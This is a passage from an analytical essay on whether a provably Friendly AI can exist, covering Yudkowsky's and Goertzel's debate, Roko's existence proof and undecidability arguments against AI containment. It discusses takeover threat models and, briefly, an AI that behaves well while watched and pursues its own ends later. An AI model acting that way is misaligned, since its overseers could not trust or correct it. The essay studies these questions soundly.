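# Can a Provably Friendly AI Exist, and How Much of AI Safety Depends on the Answer?

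## What Friendly AI is and what "provably" was meant to add

Friendly AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence of greater than human ability whose goals and actions are reliably good for people. The capital F marks a technical term, since a chatbot with pleasant manners may not be Friendly and a Friendly machine doesn't need to have feelings of friendship. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Nobody has built such a system, shown how to build one, or shown that one cannot exist. The debate soon turned to a stronger phrase, "provably Friendly AI", and much of the disagreement since then has been about what people meant by "provably".

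Muehlhauser and Bostrom stated the concern behind the term in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014): "Humans will not always be the most intelligent agents on Earth". Whatever takes over that position will greatly influence what happens to everyone else. The change could happen quickly, because an AI that is good at AI research can improve its own design, and the improved version can do the same work better. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that the danger was indifference rather than malice. Human survival takes energy and materials, and a powerful system with other uses for them would have no reason to leave them for us.

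### From good behaviour to good goals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) originally defined "Friendly AI" by behaviour, as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, with no upper limit on how advanced they might be. He added that a solution may not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because such a solution would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody can control an AI by force. A machine that behaves well only because it is weak, deceived or locked up is therefore not Friendly.

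Yudkowsky admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty answers about which behaviour counts as Friendly, and he tried to narrow the disagreement by making the right action depend on facts. In a country where the side of the road to drive on is a bitter political issue, but both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, a Friendly traffic controller would send cars down whichever side in fact produces fewer accidents. Its programmers would not have to settle the question beforehand, and they could not list every situation anyway. Yudkowsky also considered the sceptic's story of an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, and kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into computing hardware. He observed that the story works because everyone in the audience already recognises the result as unfriendly. People can make that judgement even when no one-paragraph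 definition captures it.

The same document describes a "perfect" Friendly AI, one that creates zero risk and gives its programmers no justified cause for anxiety. Yudkowsky offered this as an ideal to think about before considering the trade-offs of real design, not as a specification, but a reader could easily think the project was about certainty.

Yudkowsky's emphasis had shifted by 2006, when he announced a draft of *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008) and asked people to redirect links from the 2001 document to it. Yudkowsky (2006) described a powerful AI as an "optimization process", a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, and defined the task as choosing one whose target is good for people. "Friendly AI" now named both the body of technique and its product, "an AI created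 with specified motivations". In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues summarized the aim as benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement".

The shift from actions to motivations made talk of proof plausible. An AI's effects depend partly on the world outside it, but its motivations, if they are anywhere, are in its program, and mathematicians can prove things about programs. Yudkowsky took the model from chip design. Engineers can't issue a repair for a chip with 155 million transistors, so they prove the design correct before they make it. A person picks the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program fills in the detail, and a simple program checks every line. A proof of ten billion steps checked this way is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might check its own rewrites in the same way and so keep its goals through a long series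 of changes, though he offered this as only one possibility and left the details aside.

### The "Scary Idea"

It fell to a critic to write down why anyone would think such a proof necessary. Ben Goertzel was developing OpenCog, an open-source project in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund OpenCog, and Goertzel had for a while held the title of director of research there. When he blogged about the work, commenters told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was as good as killing everybody. His answer was *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), the full text of which is also on the site of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Goertzel said that he had found no clear statement of the argument anywhere and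 so had to construct one. It has four premises:

1. A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human-like values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for human values.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the system improves itself again and again, its intelligence grows enormously, and people have little hope of stopping it.
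4. A hard takeoff that does not begin from a "provably Friendly" design is highly likely to end in an AGI that does not respect the right of humans to exist.

The conclusion is that developing powerful AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably cause an involuntary end to the human race.

Only the last premise of this argument concerns proof. If random minds are rarely friendly, near misses in values are disastrous and takeoff is fast, then the builders must get the AI's values almost exactly right, and they may get only one attempt. Someone could accept all of that and still hope that testing or close inspection of the system would be accurate enough without a proof. The demand for proof is therefore only as strong as Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking otherwise. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he held that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has taken on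 the intended values, and he wanted techniques that would stay reliable through a billion successive self-modifications, since even a tiny chance of error at each step adds up.

Goertzel found the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced of it. He denied that human value is fragile and considered it fairly robust, since it has changed through history and already takes many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He mostly suspended judgement on the premise about proof. He had no strong sense of how probable a good outcome would be if the takeoff began from an AGI that was apparently, but not provably, friendly, and he thought experiments with early systems would answer that question. His general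 complaint was that showing a disaster to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely.

Goertzel also doubted the remedy and was "quite unconvinced" that provably safe AGI is feasible. This doubt is more awkward for the Scary Idea than his objections to its premises, because if the argument is sound and the proof is unobtainable, the only safe course is never to build AGI. Goertzel came close to saying this when he remarked that a person who fully accepted the idea should neither work on practical AGI nor publish theory about how to build it.

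In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson thought it unlikely that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, or that its creators could constrain such a machine through a provably friendly design. But he expected a sudden acceleration of economic growth, led by machine intelligence, and eventually creatures whose values differ from ours. In that sense, he considered a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI likely. He saw little point in trying to prevent it, and thought the risks of attempting a world government to do so were worse.

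The four premises are a critic's best effort to reconstruct a view that its holders had spread over many essays, so the wording, including "provably", may not be theirs. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses the reconstruction two years later, when Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute. Goertzel recalled that a member of the institute's staff had promised him a rigorous version of the argument and had not delivered it. Muehlhauser replied that he had "the same complaint" about the lack of a clear, formal write-up of the institute's main positions.

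### Three things "provably" could mean

Goertzel complained in the same post that people rarely explained what they meant by "provably." It has at least three possible meanings, which can be illustrated with claims about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. The first claim is that Deep Blue will beat Garry Kasparov. The second is only that its program searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. The third is that Deep Blue will play a forced win if one lies within the depth that the program searches completely and the hardware works.

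Claims like the one about beating Kasparov assert certainty about outcomes. Applied to AI, such a claim would be a theorem that the machine will do good in the world. Most people take "provably Friendly" to mean this, but the institute's own writers had given up that claim early. Yudkowsky and colleagues used the Deep Blue example to concede that inspecting the machine cannot settle who wins the match, though it might reveal what the machine is trying to do.

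They hoped for a more modest proof, one about the program's internal structure. Yudkowsky attached the guarantee to "the AI's internal search criterion for actions", and explicitly not to external consequences. The reasoning was that a computer chip is an almost perfectly deterministic environment, so strong guarantees about what code will do there are at least conceivable. Such a guarantee also mattered because an agent whose tactic fails can revise its picture of the world and try again, but an agent that has botched a change to its own goals may no longer have any motive to fix them.

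A structural proof does not show whether the criterion is good. A program might search with perfect constancy for something terrible, so constancy is worth having only if the initial goals were right. Goertzel had a better word for the property such a proof establishes. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), written some months before the post on the Scary Idea, he described "provably steadfast" AGI, which keeps its initial goal system even as it revises itself and becomes incomprehensible to its makers.

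The remaining possibility is a proof conditional on stated assumptions. Goertzel suggested that "provably non-dangerous" might mean that mathematical arguments imply safety when one adds assumptions "believed reasonable by some responsible party". He wondered whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute itself. Cryptographers already use "provably" in a similar way. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system would require factoring a large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but people still called the system "provably secure", and specialists understood that this assumed it was. Unlike a purely structural proof, a conditional proof can be about the world, but its conclusion depends on whether its assumptions hold.

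Together, these last two readings give the only sense of "Provably Friendly" that anyone in the debate has seriously defended. In this sense, someone proves a stated property of the system, and Friendliness should follow from that property under assumptions that are also stated.

### What MIRI disowned, and what it kept

Critics continued to attack the claim about outcomes. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) judged that "provably, or otherwise guarantee-ably, Friendly AI is not achievable", mainly because they thought it implausible that anyone could be highly certain about the future behaviour of far more intelligent beings. They added that a proof would require new mathematics, and that both Friendliness and the physical environment would be difficult to formalise. They proposed instead to bias the odds so that new systems would be "significantly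 more likely than not to be Friendly". Whether that standard seems sensible or too low depends on whether one thinks failure means extinction, so the disagreement about method is partly a disagreement about the stakes.

In October 2013 Muehlhauser replied for the institute, by then renamed MIRI, in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He conceded that no system can be provably friendly "in the strongest sense", because nobody can be fully certain that the formal specification captures everything people care about, or that the proof has no mistake in it. Some published security proofs in cryptography have turned out to be wrong. Muehlhauser thought the specification problem much harder for friendliness than for security, since it involves a lot of philosophy, and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". Because people so often misunderstood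 phrases like "provably Friendly", he added, MIRI's staff tried to avoid them.

Muehlhauser looked for an example of Yudkowsky using that exact phrase and found none, but a reader later sent him some similar ones, which he added to the post. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" and said that provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications were part of the only way he could see to hit a narrow enough target. So the critics were right that Yudkowsky had connected Friendly AI with proof, though he was mostly thinking of an AI rewriting its own code. In a 2005 mailing-list message, he denied that proof brings certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent. He valued proof because a long proof is as reliable as a short one if the axioms are consistent.

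MIRI kept the slogan that a system its makers have proved correct "might work", but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Nearly all of the post is about the modest half of this, that proof is not sufficient. The claim that proof is necessary is very strong and close to the fourth premise of the Scary Idea, and Muehlhauser gave no argument for it there. His argument supports the weaker claim that, all else equal, proofs give more confidence than one could otherwise have. A footnote softens the demand further by saying that MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AGI, and that perhaps only the top layer of control in an early system would be open to formal proof.

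### The case without the proof

Yudkowsky's case no longer depends on proof. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book's online resources include the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, and the answer begins with "No." Yudkowsky and Soares think a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof about the real world can fail whenever people are wrong about how the world works. They think that even if such a standard were attainable, it probably would not be worth meeting, and they approve of society taking justified risks.

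Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers are growing systems whose drives relate only tangentially to what the operators intended, and that disaster is the predictable default outcome at the present level of knowledge. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, as opposed to a car with faulty seatbelts. Their argument doesn't need the fourth premise in Goertzel's wording. If builders really are as far from success as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, their warning is just as strong with "provably" deleted from that premise. It is less clear whether MIRI's old slogan survives. The slogan was about proving a program correct, which is different from proving that the future will go well, so it doesn't contradict the statement "It's not about 'safety proofs'". But that statement is still far from the slogan's claim that AI without a proof "definitely won't work".

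Goertzel was no more persuaded than he had been in 2010. His *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) replies at length to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (Clark, 2025) picks out Goertzel's central claim that nobody can know with certainty that AGI will not lead to human extinction, but that the leap from that uncertainty to "everybody dies" is "a tremendous failure of imagination". Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do not demand certainty, and that their conclusion comes from how badly prepared the builders are. Goertzel's reply would be decisive if they did demand it. His older objection, that somebody has to show the disaster to be likely, still applies.

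The debate continued after MIRI's staff dropped the phrase. Other researchers have taken up a conditional form of the proof programme under the name "guaranteed safe AI", and Goertzel has objected to that too, calling provably safe AGI a potentially "very dangerous concept" in a 2024 post. Can a Friendly AI exist in a form that people could find and prove something worth knowing about? If it can't, or if nobody ever learns whether it can, how much of the argument for building powerful AI safely fails too?

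## What it means to say that a Friendly AI can exist

People who argue about whether a Friendly AI "can exist" are often arguing about different claims. There are at least five:

1. *Existence.* Some possible system is both Friendly and superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at practically everything.
2. *Provability.* Some such system has a proof of Friendliness, conditional on stated assumptions.
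3. *Constructibility.* People can find such a system and build it.
4. *Stability.* Some such system stays Friendly as it learns, rewrites itself and builds successors.
5. *Priority.* People can build such a system before anyone builds an unfriendly superintelligence.

Each of the other four claims implies existence, although provability implies it only if the proof's assumptions are true. Priority also implies constructibility. There are almost no other implications among the five claims. For example, people might build a Friendly AI by luck and have no proof that it is Friendly, or they might build one in time but have it drift later.

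Whether a Friendly AI must stay Friendly depends on the definition. Yudkowsky and colleagues made stability part of the goal when they asked for motivations that survive self-improvement, so by their definition a system that will drift was never Friendly. Under a looser definition, a machine could be Friendly today but not next year. A machine that never changes is trivially stable, so we would learn little about the self-improving kind that worried Yudkowsky from a proof that an unchanging Friendly AI can exist.

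Also, even if provability, constructibility and stability are all true, there may still be no single design that people can build, prove Friendly and trust to stay Friendly. One possible design might have a short proof, another might be easy to build, and a third might never drift.

### Existence without a construction or a proof

The board game Hex shows how something can exist even when nobody can find it. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. The mathematician John Nash argued that it is the first player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as though playing second. An extra stone never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible.

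Nash's proof does not give any of the winning strategy's moves. One could look for them by working through every position, but a 19 by 19 board has 361 cells, each empty or holding a stone of either colour, which allows up to 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. A Friendly AI might likewise be certain to exist among the possible programs but practically impossible to find. Searching for one would also be more dangerous than searching for a Hex strategy, because a player who tries a bad strategy only loses a game.

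Another toy case shows that a safe machine can exist even if a given set of axioms can't prove it safe. Suppose a machine derives the consequences of some set of mathematical axioms, one after another, and will set off a bomb if it derives a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the machine will never set off the bomb. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a program can list it. So if the machine's axioms meet those conditions, they can't prove that the machine is harmless, even though it is. Someone could prove it from stronger axioms, but would then have to wonder whether those are consistent.

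### The argument from quantifiers

The best-known argument that a Friendly AI can exist is an argument against the claim that none can. If S(x) means "x is superintelligent" and F(x) means "x is Friendly", the existence claim is ∃x (S(x) ∧ F(x)), which means that at least one possible system is both. Someone who calls Friendly AI impossible asserts ∀x (S(x) → ¬F(x)), which means that every possible superintelligence, including those nobody has thought of, fails to be Friendly.

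In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky answered the common objection that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own source code and break any constraint. He replied that an AI able to change its goals need not have a motive to do so. He also argued that calling something impossible, whether a heavier-than-air flying machine or a flight to the Moon, generalises over every approach that anyone will ever think of, and "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." The claim that Friendly AI is theoretically impossible, he wrote, covers "every possible mind design and every possible optimization process", including human beings, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer".

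The logic is right, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Some sweeping negative claims are true. Physicists, for example, don't need to inspect every proposed design for a perpetual motion machine to know that nobody will ever build one. Yudkowsky's examples are all things that people eventually did, so they show that confident claims of impossibility can be wrong, but not how often they are. One counterexample disproves a universal claim, but here it would have to be a Friendly superintelligence, which nobody has produced.

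Yudkowsky did not claim to have one. In the same passage he conceded that Friendly AI might be "humanly impossible" for many vaguely plausible reasons, and he thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but nobody will solve it in time. In the terms used here, he defended existence but had doubts about constructibility and, even more, about priority.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the whole passage and agreed that people should study the problem in detail before accepting such a grave limitation. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He also quoted a later remark in which Yudkowsky distinguished two uses of "impossible". One is a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms. The other is "I can't see any way to do that", and Yudkowsky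 said that all his own uses had been of this kind. Yampolskiy wanted to establish impossibility in the mathematical sense. He also complained that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. (Which side ought to bear the burden of proof is a separate dispute.)

A Friendly AI may be possible even if Yampolskiy is right about control. He defines the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and he rejects anything short of complete safety. But a Friendly AI might be good for people without being under their control, as a good parent is for a small child. He also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that anyone who solved this could handle the simpler cases. That focus is sensible for security planning, but an existence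 claim needs only the easiest case, and proving the hardest case hopeless would leave the easier ones open.

### Are kind humans a counterexample?

The appeal to nice humans is the only part of Yudkowsky's passage that points to an actual mind. A single kind and intelligent person is enough to refute some claims, such as that no physical system can care about others, or that intelligence as such drives out kindness.

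But a counterexample to ∀x (S(x) → ¬F(x)) must be both superintelligent (S) and friendly (F), and kind humans are not superintelligent. They are at most evidence by analogy, and the analogy has to extend from minds like ours to far more intelligent ones.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust that stretch. He pictured a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for biological life, and concluded that we can't use human nature to reason about minds in general. "One should resist the temptation to spread quantifiers over all possible minds," he wrote. This warning applies equally to the claim that every superintelligence will be hostile and to the expectation that one will be kind because some people are. The size of the map does give some support to the claim that a Friendly AI can exist, because the more kinds of mind there are,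 the more surprising it would be if none were Friendly, but it doesn't help anyone find one.

In 2001 Yudkowsky refused to call a machine Friendly if it behaved well only because it was weak or confined. Most human kindness might fail that test, because people live among others of about equal strength who can refuse, retaliate or call the police. Those who escaped such limits by becoming dictators have a poor record. Some people might stay good with unlimited power, but nobody has observed a person with the abilities of a superintelligence.

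*General purpose intelligence*, a paper on the "orthogonality thesis", more directly supports the claim that a Friendly AI can exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had formalised this thesis as the idea that an agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent. *General purpose intelligence* defends a slightly narrower version. It argues first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and then that if humans can build human-level AIs at all, they can build such AIs with any goal. If the first step is sound, it looks very likely that a Friendly AI can exist, since the good of humanity is presumably among the goals that an agent could have.

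Friendliness as defined here covers actions as well as goals, so a good goal is not enough. An agent with one may still do harm because it is mistaken about the world or because its makers described the good badly. Orthogonality also implies that just as many superintelligences with terrible goals are possible, which is why people who fear AI rely on it. It can therefore support existence while making priority look harder.

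### Roko's proof

In 2024 a pseudonymous writer called Roko tried to do better than analogy, with a nonconstructive proof that aligned superintelligence is possible. "Aligned" has largely replaced "Friendly" in this literature, and roughly means that a system pursues what people want. The argument goes as follows:

1. Physics limits how much information a bounded region of space can hold, so the world has a finite number of distinguishable states.
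2. Call a state reachable if some group of humans could in principle bring it about by acting with their hands, voices and so on.
3. Take any ranking of states from worse to better. Since there are finitely many, at least one reachable state is at the top.
4. Some course of human action leads to that state. It amounts to a function from what the humans perceive to what they do, and with finitely many possible inputs one could write the whole function down as a lookup table or a finite circuit.
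5. A machine that computes this function, and has equipment as good as human hands and voices, produces the same outputs and so reaches the same state.
6. The machine is therefore aligned with the ranking. It is also superintelligent, because Roko counts any computational process that achieves the best possible outcome as a superintelligence.

The central idea is simple. Whatever a group of humans can do by producing outputs, a machine can do by producing the same outputs.

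Roko's *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* restates the argument with copies of people in place of the table. It assumes a "Strong Form" of the Turing Test, which says that for every human H there is a machine m(H) whose outputs no detector can statistically distinguish from H's. The detector may combine people and machines and use up to 10^30 computing operations in total. Roko thinks this assumption follows almost automatically if the brain is a kind of computer, since another machine could then compute the same function.

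The post offers two definitions of a friendly AI. The weaker one requires an AI to produce the same distribution of outcomes as the current system of human government would have. The stronger one requires it to score as well, by a chosen measure of value, as the best possible team of at most ten billion humans with roughly the Earth's present resources.

The proof replaces people with copies one at a time, starting at the top with someone like the US president. If a replacement detectably changed the outcome for the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that can tell the copy from the original, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement, until machines fill every role. The proof for the stronger definition works the same way but starts from the best possible team. Nobody would have to lose a job, since the copies could receive information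 from the world and have robots carry out their decisions.

This version has two gaps that Roko would need to close. One is that the stated assumption about the detector's budget does not cover a detector made of the whole world watching for years. A common rough estimate puts the human brain at 10^15 operations per second, and at that rate eight billion people use up 10^30 operations in about a day and a half. Roko suggested that a small detector around each person would probably do as well, but admitted that this makes the proof less clean.

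The other gap is that errors add up. If each replacement may shift the probability of some outcome by ε, n replacements may shift it by as much as nε. To keep the total shift under one per cent across eight billion people, ε has to be around one part in a trillion. Requiring perfect copies avoids the problem, but the proof then needs a much stronger premise than "a machine can pass for this person". One commenter put the chance of an AI passing the strong test below one per cent.

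### What the replies leave standing

Commenters on the 2024 proof criticized its definition of "superintelligence" most strongly, and I think they were right to. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence can be good for people is thinking of a machine far more intelligent and competent than any human, so an answer must show that this kind of competence is compatible with good outcomes. Roko instead showed that some computational process achieves a good outcome, and then called that process a superintelligence. One could "prove" in the same way that any political ideology can produce the best possible society, by imagining that society and then calling its government an example of the ideology.

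Another commenter proposed defining a superintelligence as a system that beats ten billion humans at every endeavour by a wide margin. Roko replied that refraining from dangerous research is also an endeavour, so such a system must beat people at restraint too. The commenter objected that a machine which permanently disables itself is no longer superintelligent, but granted that a more capable system should be better at holding back. If "aligned" means only that the machine does not make things notably worse, this informal argument may be more persuasive than the formal one. But the superintelligence it describes does no harm because it does very little, and a Friendly AI is supposed to be good for people.

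Several objections concerned the machine's physical existence. A real computer gives off heat and takes time to answer, and both affect the world it is meant to steer. Another objection was about counting. If a region has N possible states, there are 2^N yes-or-no functions on those states, which is always more than N. Any device in the region is itself one of those states, so most of the functions have no device to compute them. Roko answered the counting objection by saying that the function only has to exist and no physical state has to implement it, and the objection about heat and time by saying that the proof concerns a mathematical object with no physical footprint. But if the existence claim is about mathematical objects alone, it doesn't show whether a Friendly AI could run anywhere. Roko also said that a "functional approximation" of the table would fit easily into the world, need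 less thinking time than human brains and give off less heat than a team of human advisers. Roko gave no argument in the thread for this claim, which is the one that matters.

The weaker definition of friendliness in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* has the odd consequence that if human government as it stands would end in disaster, a perfect copy that ends in the same disaster still counts as friendly. If the real governments were going to permit an unfriendly superintelligence, the copies would permit it too. One commenter gave dictatorship, corruption and wars of aggression as examples of how human institutions are already misaligned. Roko replied that an AI that does no worse than the world without AI would already be a considerable success, and that people who want to stop AI are also limiting the future to what human teams can do.

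The stronger definition includes teams of people who have never lived but are humanly possible, and the best of ten billion such people would far outdo any existing government. If brains compute and machines can copy the computation closely enough, then something more capable than any single person and as benevolent as the best human team is possible. I count this as real support for a modest form of the existence claim. But the argument covers only what human teams could achieve. A superintelligence might have options that no human team could carry out or even understand, and people most need to know whether it is Friendly when it comes to those options.

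An engineer gains even less, because the lookup table needs a row for every possible input. Inputs of only a thousand bits would require 2^1000 rows, or about 10^301, and nobody knows what to write in them. Roko recognised the danger of treating the existence of a solution as a way to find it. When a commenter sketched a design that would search for the best outcome by a formula, Roko compared it to looking for a childminder. Choosing the best of twenty local candidates by some measure of quality for money is probably fine, but searching every arrangement of matter that fits into a cube two metres wide is not. That space certainly contains a perfect childminder, but the arrangement with the highest score may be terrible in ways that nobody thought to exclude.

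Copying people avoids such a search, but someone still has to do the copying. One critic suggested that the post would be better as a conditional. If people could make a machine that builds faithful imitations of humans, most of the technical problem would go away, leaving ordinary politics and the task of stopping everyone else from building superintelligent black boxes. The critic thought all three tasks were hard and that failing at any of them would be catastrophic. Roko thought making the imitations was by far the easiest and proposed training them on data from slightly superhuman AI. The existence proof has no bearing on these disagreements about what can be built and what to prioritize.

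### "Solvable in principle"

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, noticed that researchers often assert in one confident sentence that alignment is solvable in principle. They sometimes add a loose analogy, saying that humans can align with other humans, that language models already do much of what we want, or that engineers have solved other problems that looked impossible. In *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, Ellen asked anyone who had made the claim to explain each term in it. Ellen thought a great deal depended on the answer, because "If alignment is not solvable, then the alignment community is not viable."

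One respondent took "possible in principle" to mean that a thing lies in the space of possible mathematical things, whether or not humans can find it. Another answered that someone solves alignment in some possible worlds, counting every world consistent with the laws of logic as possible. On this reading, alignment would be solvable in principle even if it could be solved only in worlds where nobody assassinated Abraham Lincoln in 1865, in which case nobody alive today could solve it.

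This makes the claim much easier to defend but almost useless for Ellen's purpose. A research community needs a solution that people can reach from the present state of the world, preferably soon. Geometry has a similar ambiguity. Every angle has an exact third, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a straightedge and compass can construct it for every angle. A marked ruler makes this possible. Whether trisecting every angle is "possible in principle" therefore depends on which tools are allowed. People who say that alignment is possible in principle seldom specify what methods they have in mind.

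The meaning of "alignment" varies at least as much. Yampolskiy wants complete safety, while Roko is satisfied with matching human teams. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky set the bar far lower, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". A superintelligence that killed almost everyone would pass this test, though nobody would call it Friendly. He set the bar there to show how bad he thinks the situation is, since he considers even this too difficult at present. But *AGI Ruin* also states that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle", so the claim that a Friendly AI can exist is compatible with near despair about building one in time.

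### Defining Friendly AI by its success

Some critics have suspected that the term "Friendly AI" obscures the question of whether such a machine is possible. If a Friendly AI is by definition a machine that reliably does good, then any machine that fails was not a Friendly AI, and no failure can count against the idea. People can then describe what a Friendly AI would do for us without asking whether any machine could fit the description.

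Defenders answer that mathematicians routinely assume that something exists before proving it. To solve a construction problem in geometry, one first assumes that the figure exists, works out what properties it must have, and then uses them to construct it and prove the result correct. The method is sound, but only the final construction and proof show that the figure exists. For example, there is no general method for trisecting an arbitrary angle with straightedge and compass, but someone who assumed there was one could derive its properties for years without discovering the mistake.

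Roko's critics made a similar complaint about the strong Turing Test. One pointed out that an AI might imitate a human perfectly while watched and pursue its own ends later, as a con artist might behave well at a job interview for a bank and rob it once hired. Roko replied that such an AI has failed the test, because the strong test covers behaviour at all times, and that the test is a mathematical criterion, like a building's centre of mass, rather than an exam anyone sits. The critic then asked what use it was, since it seemed to reduce to "aligned AI = aligned AI". I think this is slightly unfair, because human behaviour is a standard people know something about, and a faithful copy of a murderer would pass without being aligned. But the critic was right that a criterion covering all future behaviour cannot serve as a check before the machine is switched on.

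Defining a Friendly AI by its success does no harm if people still ask whether any machine can meet the definition. They can show that one can by producing it, or that none can by deriving a contradiction from the definition. The most ambitious attempts to derive a contradiction start from theorems that no program can decide certain questions.

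## What undecidability theorems rule out

The halting problem is to determine, given the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, and Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result.

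To prove this, suppose someone had a checker that was always right. They could then write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. The contrary program runs forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's answer about it must be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

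In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and not on how its text is written. Such a property is undecidable unless every program has it or none does. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it correctly recognises prime numbers, though it is easy to check whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines.

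"Never harms people" is undecidable for the same reason. Suppose somebody has defined harm precisely, which is a large assumption, and has a checker that can tell whether any given program will harm anyone when it runs on any given input. That person could solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anything, and then does something that harms people.
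3. Give the new program to the checker without running it.
4. If T stops on I, the new program goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, it never gets that far. So the verdict "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.

Nobody can solve the halting problem, so nobody can have a harm checker that works for every program.

### The case against containment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases an argument about AI on this reduction. The argument drew wide press attention when a journal published it in 2021. The paper assumes a best case in which people have already written perfectly reliable control strategies in a programming language. The superintelligent machine runs a program R, which takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world through its output. The machine is "containable" if some control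 procedure blocks R whenever R would harm humans and lets it run otherwise. Such a procedure would need to include a harm checker.

Because the reduction is about all programs, it doesn't by itself apply to a superintelligence, which would be one particular program. To extend it to a single program R, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that R can simulate any other program, that the state of the world may contain any such program, and that R's language has at least one operation that harms humans. Under these assumptions, deciding whether even a fixed R will harm humans on an arbitrary input would require solving the halting problem.

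Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the control procedure must let every harmless run go ahead. No theorem rules out a more cautious procedure, which approves only what it can prove harmless and blocks everything else. It would never let harm through, though it would sometimes block something harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues think it would block too much to be useful. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, while people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't follow from Turing's theorem.

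The ability to simulate any program is also less dangerous than the argument implies. A web browser runs whatever program a page sends it, but its designers can confine those programs to a "sandbox" that has no instruction for deleting the user's files. They can then show that no program will delete the files without predicting what each one will compute. The reduction works only if a program can perform a harmful operation after an arbitrary computation. Alfonseca and colleagues could answer that a superintelligence could do harm through ordinary actions such as sending a message, whose effect depends on who reads it. This is a serious difficulty, but it comes from the complexity of the world and would remain even if every program halted.

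Their closing claim is more modest than their title. They point out that people open apps on their phones every day without proof that this won't start a nuclear war, yet everyone is confident for practical purposes that it won't. They doubt such confidence would carry over to superintelligence, and conclude that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee "null catastrophic risk" from another. This conclusion is true of arbitrary AIs.

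### One program at a time

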